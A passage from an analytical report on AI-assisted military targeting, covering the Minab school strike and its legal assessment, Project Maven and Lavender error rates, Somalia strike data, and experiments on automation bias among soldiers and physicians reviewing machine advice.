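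Lawyers generally take "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time. A crew with two minutes to decide about a moving launcher can do less than a staff with years to study a building. Prospect, which cites the Oxford scholar Janina Dill on the duty to verify, points out that the use of a guided missile means the military had selected this target in advance. The rush to finish the target list probably wouldn't excuse much either, because the United States chose the date of the attack.

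The Pentagon's Law of War Manual treats a civilian school as protected unless "the available information evaluated in good faith" indicates that it is a military objective. A defence of the strike would probably rely on this passage, since the staff seem to have honestly believed that the site was a naval facility. The difficulty for that defence is that the analyst's remark was available in a US government system, and the business listings were available to anyone. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting and civilian harm, told Turse that attack planners commonly work with outdated images, but that a targeteer should treat images and initial intelligence only as a starting point. He called the strike a failure of basic targeting standards.

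Iran had duties too. Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, notes that Article 58 requires governments to protect civilians under their control, and concludes that Iran should not have put a school next to a military compound. Amnesty International has also called on Iran to move civilians away from military sites where feasible. Even if Iran failed in its duty, the United States would still be bound by its own, because civilians don't lose their legal protection when one side breaks the law.

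Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) argues that an armed force that uses AI to support targeting must take precautions to ensure that the system is accurate and reliable. On this view, if a command's staff expect software to flag stale records, the command must find out whether it does. That seems sensible, and it would apply whatever Palantir's contract specifies, because the attacker has to verify the target and cannot pass that duty to a supplier.

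A breach of the duty to verify is not automatically a war crime. Rona (2026), in *The Iranian School Strike*, asks separately whether the strike was a violation and whether it was a crime. Most war crimes require proof of the attacker's state of mind. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026) quotes Orenstein, who thought in March that the strike was not necessarily a war crime but was much worse than an unremarkable mistake. Orenstein suggested using Article 92 of American military law, under which a prosecutor would have to prove that someone culpably neglected a legal duty, but not that anyone meant to hit a school.

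### What the UN mission found

A United Nations fact-finding mission went further on 17 September. The UN Human Rights Council created this group of independent experts in 2022 to examine abuses in Iran. The experts interviewed 73 people and studied satellite images, photographs and videos, according to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. The United States didn't respond to their requests for information.

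The mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, partly because more than one missile had hit it. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The experts wrote that the American failure to update its databases and verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". They noted that the murals, signs and playground were visible in public sources before the strike. Common Dreams' *UN Experts Say US War Crimes Likely in Iran School, Sports Complex* reported that the experts also cited statements by President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as signs that the US government had made protecting civilians a lower priority.

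The mission found that the US military meant to hit the building it struck. It did not find that American officials knowingly attacked children, although some headlines suggested it had. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, for example, begins by reporting that the United States "intentionally targeted a school building". The mission defined the mental element of the crime as recklessness, meaning that the United States knew of a substantial risk that the building was civilian and attacked regardless. It also reported that outdated intelligence and other failures of verification were the most likely explanation, a view it took from civil society groups it considered credible.

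The case for a war crime therefore depends heavily on what the people who approved the strike knew. If they believed the record was current, they may have been careless, but it is hard to argue that they were aware of a substantial risk. If CNN's sources are right and commanders set aside a warning about this record, recklessness is much easier to argue. A general warning about old Iranian records would fall in between. Maven's logs could be as useful to lawyers as to engineers, because they may show what the approvers knew.

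Even lawyers who are critical of the war have doubts about the mission's reasoning. *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) calls the whole attack on Iran an illegal act of aggression and treats it as certain that both the United States and Israel have committed war crimes in it, but finds the mission's analysis unconvincing. Rona (2026) writes in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission could have said more to make its case.

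The term "indiscriminate" fits the Minab strike awkwardly. Lawyers usually apply it to attacks that aren't directed at a specific military target, or that use weapons too imprecise for the place. In Minab, precise missiles hit the building that the staff had chosen. The mission's argument is easier to follow if it means that the failure to verify the target made the attack indiscriminate, but that is a less familiar use of the term.

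The finding isn't binding. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the mission can't bring charges. National courts or the International Criminal Court could use its evidence, but the United States isn't a member of the International Criminal Court. The White House said the Human Rights Council had achieved nothing, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility.

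### The unpublished inquiry

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg. But on 7 March President Trump told reporters that he thought Iran had done it. Four days later, officials told Turse that a preliminary investigation had blamed an American "targeting error". Cooper then ordered a full inquiry and chose an Air Force general from outside his command to lead it. The general submitted the findings in April, and they have been under review at Central Command since.

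The military also held back the full intelligence review, which is usually the third stage of damage assessment. CNN reported that as of early July the military had not ordered one for Minab. One source told CNN that the review could not run alongside the independent inquiry. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when a similar assessment contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites and the administration then fired the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, Central Command let only a few officers see what investigators had learned from the service members involved. Commanders still choosing targets in Iran from the same databases might therefore never have learned what went wrong in Minab.

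In mid-October, advisers to Hegseth indicated that the report would not come out before the 3 November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officials said the report had been almost finished for months, while the Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was still going on.

Members of Congress have tried to get an answer. The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft has a similar aim. In September Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth that cited the school. 24sata's *Pentagon nakon izbora sprema izviješće o napadu na školu u Iranu* mentions that more than 70 Democrats wrote to Hegseth on 8 October, asking him to explain the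 civilian deaths in Iran. By early December there was still no sign that the Pentagon had released the report.

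## How often are machine-made assessments wrong?

The school in Minab was one of more than 1,000 targets that US forces struck on the first day of the war. Nobody has published how many of the others were wrong, and published error rates are also scarce for other software that helps build target packages. The few available figures measure different things, so comparing them requires some arithmetic.

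A false positive is a harmless object that the software labels as a target, such as a milk tanker marked as a missile launcher. A false negative is a real target that the software misses. Precision is the share of flagged objects that really are targets, and recall is the share of real targets that the software finds. Either can be high while the other is very low.

### Why most alarms can be false

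A hypothetical detector searches images containing 10,000 objects, 200 of them real targets. It finds 90 percent of the real targets and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other objects.

| | Real targets | Harmless objects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |

Only 180 of the 670 flags are correct, a precision of 27 percent. Precision is this low despite a 90 percent detection rate and a 5 percent false alarm rate because harmless objects outnumber targets by 49 to 1. Wrongly flagging 5 percent of the harmless objects produces 490 false flags.

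The same detector would be much more precise when facing an armoured column. If 2,000 of the 10,000 objects were targets, it would give 1,800 true alarms and 400 false ones, a precision of 82 percent. Late in a war, when only 20 targets might be left, it would give 18 true alarms and 499 false ones. A precision figure from one place and month therefore can't be assumed to hold in another, even if the software works as before.

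Staff can reduce false alarms by raising the score an object needs before the detector flags it. With a stricter setting, the detector might find 70 percent of the targets and wrongly flag 0.5 percent of the other objects. That gives 140 true alarms and 49 false ones, so about three-quarters of the flags are right, but the detector now misses 60 real targets instead of 20. A commander who fears a missile attack may well prefer the looser setting.

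Accuracy can be the least informative figure, though officials quote it most often. The detector in the table is 95 percent accurate because it sorts 9,490 of the 10,000 objects correctly, but a detector that never flagged anything would be 98 percent accurate. Defence Blog reported that the NGA, in its request for mapping software, also asked for confidence scores to guide the analysts who correct the results. These scores may be more useful than the 90 percent accuracy threshold, because analysts can use them to find the doubtful cases.

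The NGA handles so many detections that even a low error rate would produce many mistakes. MeriTalk quoted Whitworth, then the agency's director, on sifting through "the millions of detectors we get a day", by which he presumably meant detections. If 1 percent of a million detections were wrong, analysts would have 10,000 errors to find every day.

### From wrong flags to wrong strikes

The most important error rate for civilians near a target is the share of approved targets that are wrong, because a false alarm rejected before approval harms nobody. If that share is 1 percent, 100 strikes a day will include one error on average, and 1,000 will include ten.

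No public source gives the actual error rate for the war with Iran. By 9 April 2026, US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets, according to Vision of Humanity (2026), a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace. At an error rate of 1 percent, about 130 of those targets would have been wrong, and at 0.1 percent, about 13.

Better software doesn't necessarily bring the total down. GZERO Media (2026), summarising an interview with Manson, reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. If the new tools had also halved the error rate, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, a command that used the full capacity would go from 10 wrong targets a day to 25. Each package would be more reliable than before, and more people would still be at risk from mistakes. (These are illustrative rates, and a processed target isn't always a struck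 one.)

### Where the 60 percent figure came from

The most widely repeated accuracy figures for Maven are 60 percent for the software and 84 percent for people. They appear to come from a Bloomberg feature published at the end of February 2024, which OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) excerpted. The feature opens with an exercise in the summer of 2020, in which a program picked out a decommissioned tank in satellite images of a training ground, soldiers confirmed the choice, and a rocket destroyed the tank. It was the first time American soldiers had struck a target that an AI program had located and identified.

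York (2024), in *NYT*, relays that soldiers using various kinds of imagery could correctly identify a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven's accuracy was closer to 60 percent and fell to 30 percent in snow. York's article is mostly about a New York Times report on Maven in Ukraine, so a reader could easily take these figures for battlefield results from there.

*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, another retelling, refers to "objects" in general instead of a tank, which makes a narrow result sound like a score for the whole system. Neither retelling gives the date of the test, the number of images or the rate of false alarms. The figures can therefore show only how well versions from early 2024 or before recognised one type of vehicle.

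Maven's 60 percent figure is most naturally read as the share of tanks that the software recognised, which means it missed or mislabelled the other 40 percent. If there were 200 tanks, it would have recognised 120. The figure would be the same whether the software flagged no tractors as tanks or a thousand, so on this reading it does not show that two in five of Maven's targets were wrong. Even if the figure were instead the share of the software's tank labels that were correct, a person still had to confirm each label, and nobody has said how many of the wrong ones became strikes.

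### Other terrain and newer tests

Some evidence on false alarms comes from Maven's first algorithms, which the project sent to Somalia at the end of 2017 to find objects in drone video. Kraus (2026) writes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book on the project, that the detections were wrong more than half the time. Unlike the figures for tanks, this one measures precision. A tool with very poor precision can still be worth having if somebody has time to discard its false alarms. During one live raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

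Performance also depended heavily on the setting. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Manson found that the first models were less than 30 percent accurate in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 percent. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of the book, reports that models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan had a 30 percent rate in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle rather than dusty yellow ground. The algorithms also performed poorly on tanks that had lost their turrets.

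Such gaps can close quickly. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson recounts that when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, staff gathered new satellite images of the long line of tanks heading for Kyiv and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight. So a low score from one month may be out of date by the next. A high score may also go out of date because of what Manson describes as drift, the tendency of an algorithm to become less accurate as conditions move away from those it was trained on.

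Computer vision has improved a good deal since early 2024, and Maven's models have very probably improved too, but the 60 percent figure is still the latest one public. Recent announcements mostly concern recognition software that runs on drones, which is a harder problem and has less computing power available. Manson said in March 2026 that this software had not yet succeeded on the drones the Pentagon wanted it for, although algorithms had sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration.

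In July a sergeant major told reporters that software for hunting enemy drones was heading in the right direction but still needed work, according to Defense Daily's *Media Gaggle With Sgt. Maj. Kellen Rowley*. The Army has since tried a different recognition tool with an operational unit. ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* describes training images from a range of environments and a planned flight test in Arizona. Both should help with the terrain problem, but the article gives no error rate. The Brennan Center has pointed out that many claims about how well military AI works remain untested. The services may have better unpublished numbers. If so, releasing a precision figure alongside a detection rate would settle many arguments with little effort.

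### The claims about Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported, from interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers, that Israel's Lavender software had marked about 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Their sources said the army had checked a random sample of several hundred names early in the war and found about 90 percent correct. The widely quoted error rate of 10 percent comes from that check.

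The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. No outsider has been able to inspect the software or the sample, so the evidence for the error rate is the testimony of people whom +972 and Local Call considered credible.

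Taken at face value, a 10 percent error rate on 37,000 names means about 3,700 people wrongly marked, though not all of them would have been attacked. The true number could be higher or lower, because a sample reflects the software's settings when it was drawn. If officers later lowered the score needed to put a person on the list, they would have added names and probably raised the error rate. The rate also depends on how checkers define a militant. Two checkers might disagree about whether a man who once carried messages for Hamas was a militant or a civilian.

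The sources also described very short reviews. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day. According to Vision of Humanity, reviewers used that time to check that the target was male, since Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad do not recruit women. This check would catch a woman marked by mistake but not a man with no link to either group. At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks.

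### Somalia before and after Maven

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) tries to measure harm on the ground in Somalia, which test scores and samples of names don't do. It uses the records of Airwars, a British group that collects reports of civilian harm from military strikes. The Intercept published it jointly with Airwars on 18 November. The analysis compares the two years before December 2017, when Maven's algorithms arrived at an airbase used by American special forces, with the two years after. Bot Mutiny summarises the main numbers, and the last row below follows from them.

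| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths occurred because strikes were deadlier on average. Maven could have contributed to both the number of strikes and their deadliness, since its purpose was to find more targets faster. Shabibi considers the rise in strikes consistent with that purpose.

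But other things changed at almost the same time. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), this removed an Obama-era rule that required near certainty before a strike. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more widely. Each of these changes could have raised the number of strikes, the harm per strike or both.

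The increase had also started before the software could have caused it. Jessica Purkiss of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 161 US strikes in Yemen and Somalia in Trump's first year in office, more than triple the year before, in a report that Airwars now archives. Maven was deployed near the end of that year. Kraus adds that the special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. Maven may therefore have had no influence on strikes for part of the "after" period.

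Later years also suggest that the number of strikes changes more with the president than with the software in use. US forces carried out 63 strikes in Somalia in 2019 but only 51 in all four years of Joe Biden's presidency, according to figures quoted by Common Dreams. Maven spread through the US military during those four years. By 1 December 2026, US forces had carried out at least 104 strikes in Somalia that year (DeCamp, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, 2026).

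The casualty data also has problems. The analysis gives a minimum of 104 civilian deaths over its four years, but Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, a summary page covering the campaign since 2007, gives a minimum of only 91 for the entire period. That figure counts incidents where the US has confirmed civilian deaths or Airwars rates the reporting as at least fair. The page's minimum rises to 244 if every local allegation is counted. The most likely explanation is that the analysis used a broader set of allegations than the 91 figure does. This matters because weakly sourced allegations could be more common in one period than the other.

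It is also not always clear who carried out a strike. Several countries' forces operate in Somalia, and New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that broad criteria can attribute other countries' strikes to the United States. Narrow criteria can miss US strikes, because the US has in the past passed off covert strikes as someone else's.

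Official counts are hardly more reliable. US forces have confirmed five civilian deaths in Somalia since 2007, while Airwars puts the number at 91 to 167. An internal document obtained by The Intercept (2019) showed that Africa Command had tracked 14 allegations in 2018 and judged two of them credible. The document and a former commander's remarks suggested that the command might be counting all military-aged men killed in strikes as combatants. If so, the error rate would leave out any such man who was targeted by mistake. Since 2025, as DeCamp notes, Africa Command has not shared its casualty estimates or civilian harm assessments, so repeating the analysis for this year's strikes would be even harder.

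Shabibi finds no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, as its advocates claim, and acknowledges that the other changes contributed to the rise. That seems right, although the same data can't show that Maven made targeting less accurate either. Asked about the findings, Palantir said that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians, but gave no figures. To test AI's effect, researchers would need the Pentagon to disclose which strikes used it, so that they could compare strikes with and without AI in the same months and under the same rules.

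### When the detection is right and the judgement is wrong

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State group, near the Syrian village of Barisha. According to Shabibi, who draws on Manson's book, the Maven software detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A farm worker named Barakat says he was in the vehicle with two friends, on the way home from an olive press. The friends died, and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

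If Barakat's account is true, the computer vision software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was to treat that vehicle as a threat. The detection would have counted as a success in a test of the software, and a better detector would not have prevented the mistake.

The other case comes from American strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that Maven helped identify the targets. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. His death doesn't establish that Maven picked a wrong target, because a strike on a real weapons store can also kill someone nearby. Detection scores, wrong targets and civilian deaths are separate measures, and a system can do well on one and badly on another. For example, an out-of-date record like the one for the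 Minab school wouldn't affect a detector's score.

### Plans written by machines

The US military has also begun to compare machine-made attack plans with those made by its own staff. In May 2025 the 41st Field Artillery Brigade, based in Germany, tried out CamoGPT, a language model that the Army runs on a secret network, over a five-day training cycle during a multinational exercise. *Finding Blind Spots, Gaining Tempo*, by Maxwell, Roger and Davis, describes the trial.

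The planners gave the model the information a command post would normally have, including expected enemy positions, a list of the most valuable targets, surveillance coverage, ammunition forecasts and the plan for friendly troops. They asked only for plans to attack with artillery and rockets. In under five minutes, the model produced several coherent plans, each with a ranking of targets, an order of attack, and the sensors and resupplies needed. Human planners worked on the same problem, and staff compared the results.

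CamoGPT was faster and identified problems a hurried staff might overlook, such as gaps in surveillance and flaws in the order of attacks. It was weaker at coordinating with moving troops, planning deception and making judgements that depended on context. It could not analyse terrain, and it performed poorly when the inputs were badly organised. Maxwell and colleagues conclude that people must still refine the plans.

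The trial is useful experience, but it gives no error rate. The brigade's own officers ran it and wrote the article, which doesn't report how many plans they compared or whether the judges knew which ones the machine had written. More importantly for target packages, CamoGPT was given the list of valuable targets. If that list had included a furniture workshop labelled as a missile workshop, CamoGPT would presumably have scheduled an attack on it, and the judges could still have rated the plan excellent.

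The US Air Force's DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) come closer to a contest. Military crews and software from several companies receive the same battle-management problems, such as which aircraft to send against a sudden threat, and evaluators judge the options they produce. After an early round in 2025, Major General Robert Claude said the software was much faster and produced more options, but not all of them were viable. Some errors were subtle, such as choosing a sensor that wouldn't work in the weather.

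The Air Force reported that the software did much better in a later round. It said that 97 percent of the best software's solutions were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the human ones. Machine planning may therefore already be better than rushed human planning at some well-defined tasks, although the comparison somewhat favours the machines because it sets the best of several products against human teams in general. As in the CamoGPT trial, a "viable" plan is one that would work against the target as described. Evaluators invent the targets in an exercise, so these results don't show whether software can identify real targets correctly.

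### People make mistakes too

How much machine errors matter depends mostly on how well people would have done. In the 2024 figures, people recognised 84 percent of tanks and software recognised 60 percent. But people can recognise only what they look at. When Project Maven began, human analysts could get through as little as 4 percent of the drone footage, according to AIChief. If they recognised 84 percent of the tanks in that footage, they would find about 3 percent of all the tanks the drones had filmed, assuming the tanks were evenly spread. Software that processed all the footage and recognised 60 percent would find far more. Analysts choose what to watch, so the actual gap would be smaller, but still large.

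People also miss things in the footage they do watch. Manson told Bateman about five people who watched one screen all day and still missed a lot. And they misjudge what they see. During the withdrawal from Kabul in 2021, a US drone strike that did not use Maven killed ten civilians. One member of the Maven team later argued that those people would be alive if protests at Google had not delayed the project. Another said an algorithm "would never have taken that shot" in a friendly-fire incident he had witnessed in 2011.

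Neither claim can be tested now. The first assumes that software would have caught a mistake about what a man and his car were doing, which is harder than finding the car. A Google engineer who had opposed the company's work on Maven complained to Manson that people always say AI will save lives but "don't really specify how". Kraus thinks this is too dismissive, since AI can spot civilians people overlook, but agrees that the overall effect on civilian deaths is unclear.

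There is no public human error rate for whole target packages. No public study has had independent analysts recheck a set of finished packages, some built by hand and some with software. Critics can point to Barisha and supporters to Kabul, but neither case shows which method is wrong more often.

### Why one model repeats the same mistake

Even if a model and a group of analysts had the same error rate, their mistakes would be distributed differently. At the soldiers' rate of 84 percent, two soldiers looking at the same picture would both miss the tank less than 3 percent of the time, if their errors are independent. Running one model twice on the same picture usually gives the same answer, so the second run is unlikely to find a tank that the first one missed.

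The same applies to false alarms. A tired analyst may mistake a milk tanker for a missile launcher, and a colleague on the next shift may correct the mistake. If a model has learned that a long cylinder on a lorry is a launcher, it will tend to flag every similar tanker in the country, for every headquarters that uses it. When those headquarters compare results, their agreement will look like confirmation. Success dropped between Afghanistan and the Philippines because of an error of this kind. The models had learned what people look like against pale ground, so they failed repeatedly in the jungle.

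Shared errors also come in clusters. An average of ten wrong targets a day could mean ten every day, or none for a month and then 300 on the day a campaign reaches a new kind of terrain. After a month of good results, a command would have little reason to expect the 300. Albergotti blamed people rather than AI for the Minab strike, but warned that automation could in the worst case make deadly errors at scale.

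Human errors aren't fully independent either. The offices that reviewed the Belgrade target all relied on the same few maps, and analysts who trained on the same pictures will make some of the same mistakes. A second model from a different company could help, but only to the extent that the two models learned from different data.

One advantage of a shared model is that a correction reaches everyone who uses it. Retraining a thousand analysts to recognise a tank without a turret would take months, whereas engineers updated the algorithms for Ukraine overnight. But somebody first has to notice the pattern and report it, and an update that corrects the errors on the milk tankers can introduce a new mistake for every user on the same day.

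## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

If a model mistakes milk tankers for missile launchers, it does no harm as long as the people who approve targets reject the tankers every time. Psychologists have long studied how well people spot a machine's mistakes, mostly in aviation and medicine. The few experiments with soldiers are recent.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias can lead to errors of commission or omission. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by approving an attack on a furniture workshop because the software lists it as a missile workshop. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because no alert came, as may have happened before the Minab strike if staff expected Maven to flag old records. Omissions are probably harder to prevent, since without an alert the reviewer has nothing to disagree with.

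The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when they have good evidence that it is reliable. This can also cause deaths. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

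A more accurate machine can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments in which people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Someone who has seen 200 correct labels has little reason to study the next one. As Maven's models improve, they should make fewer mistakes, but reviewers may well catch a smaller share of them.

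### Friendly or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it was friendly or enemy from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They had five practice rounds with no time limit, and learned after each one whether they had been right. In the ten real rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to decide, and something obscured part of the aircraft.

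After each answer, most participants received advice and could revise their answer. The researchers varied three things at random: whether the advice came from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", whether the adviser had completed "extensive testing and training" or was still going through it, and whether the advice was right. This produced eight conditions. In a ninth, participants received no advice and could not revise their answer.

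People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But the advice was often right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. The results at the top of the scale also depend on few people, since only 25 participants fully answered both factual questions about AI.

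In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a small amount of course credit. The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors only for AI advice in the easier rounds, where a careful participant could check it against a guide.

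| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easy rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer, share of all those rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct advice, share of all those rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

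The adjusted estimates are the better measure of automation bias. The 3.9 and 9.0 percent figures are lower mainly because they also count rounds in which the advice was right, so following it could not have caused an error.

Even the adjusted figures probably understate the danger, because wrong advice could mislead only people who had started with the right answer. If participants did about as well in the real rounds as in practice, wrong advice misled initially correct cadets about one time in nine, and initially correct members of the public about one time in three. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit.

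Kahn and colleagues treat the last row of the table as algorithm aversion and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias in both groups. That conclusion is doubtful. They say they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but the number of rounds is about what one would expect if they had included every easy round with AI advice. If so, a cadet who correctly answered "friendly", heard the AI agree and kept the answer would count as having rejected good advice. The researchers acknowledge that people may have had reasons other than distrust for not switching.

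The experiment also can't show why the cadets did better. They knew more about AI, and the researchers tentatively credit their education, but in the statistical model, knowing more about AI didn't predict fewer errors. The two surveys were also three years apart, and ChatGPT came out in between. The public scored only 52 percent in practice, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing lose little by taking advice. But the cadets still made fewer errors after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so something else about them mattered.

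The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly completed its testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-judged trust, and in real life it might be. But in the experiment, the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one. An officer whose targets are in a jungle could likewise defer more to a system because it passed a test in Arizona.

### Soldiers who preferred their own judgement

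In an Israeli experiment, military personnel showed distrust of targeting software, although many lawyers and ethicists had expected deference. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July, reports the experiment, which tested a replica of a real targeting system on 2,015 military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). One of the researchers, Shereshevsky, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if the strike would do a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with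 clear limitations.

The result is good evidence that soldiers do not simply approve whatever a computer suggests. It is weaker evidence that they catch its mistakes, because a general reluctance to trust software would stop good strikes as well as bad ones. Participants were less wary of the software when they had more detail, which helps only when the software is right.

In Australia, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, showed officer cadets short videos of a stranger approaching a reconnaissance team and had them choose whether to shoot or hold fire. The stranger carried a weapon, a camera or a phone, and the on-screen label was right, wrong or missing. Fifty-four cadets watched clear videos and 27 others watched blurred ones. The labels made no significant difference in either group. In one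 comparison from the clear videos, cadets decided correctly 78.6 percent of the time with right labels and 75.9 percent with wrong ones.

The cadets made many mistakes of their own. For one set of clear videos, the researchers estimated that a cadet had a 94 percent chance of deciding correctly when a person in military clothing held a rifle, but only a 32 percent chance when the person held an oddly shaped camera. That means about two-thirds of the cadets would have shot someone with a camera, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description elsewhere of the cadets as hesitant to shoot. Correct labels could have prevented many of the cadets' errors if they had relied on them.

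Many cadets said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first wrong one. Most also stayed confident in their decisions, including the wrong ones. A targeteer would probably react the same way to an obvious error, such as a tanker with a dairy's name on its side. But if the error is in an old record, the targeteer may never notice it and will have no reason to be more careful.

### When the advice comes with reasons

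Reviewers can easily ignore a label on a video, but a language model can produce reasons, citations and replies to objections. The best evidence on how people respond to these comes from outside the military.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, at first alone. They then saw a model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could revise their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones.

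The sources strongly influenced those reversals. When a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the model's answer. If at least one did, the physician kept it in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the model's better-supported errors may have been harder to detect. Even so, a target card with two pieces of intelligence attached looks a lot like an answer with two citations, and a hurried reviewer could easily mistake the photo of timber at the shed for supporting evidence.

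Reviewers also need to find out when they have been wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss difficult reasoning questions with language models, some of which always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the models that were always right persuaded them 67 percent of the time, and the models that were always wrong 21 percent. Without that feedback, the models that were always wrong persuaded them more often than the ones that were always right, 48 percent of the time compared with 38 percent.

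People who approve targets usually don't find out whether they were right, because pictures taken after a strike seldom show what a building was used for. An officer could therefore approve many wrong targets and still have a record that looks excellent.

Adding more reviewers may help less than expected. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes research on flight crews who received wrong automated cues. They took the wrong action more often than crews using a paper checklist did, and they talked to each other less before acting. Three officers who each assume the software has checked the record may add little more protection than one.

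### What a reviewer needs in order to disagree

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional human rights commission in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She argued that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Her argument and the experiments together suggest that a reviewer needs the underlying evidence, enough time and skill to judge it, a source independent of the machine, and no penalty for refusing.

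Suppose the shed's card reaches an officer's screen in the "Sent for Approval" column, on a board like the one in Palantir's product sheet. The officer can open the attachments and see some of the evidence, but can't see what the software left out. It may also be impossible to establish why a model flagged the shed. Joseph Chapa, a scholar of military ethics, told the same hearing that recommendations from more complex systems can be difficult to reconstruct afterwards.

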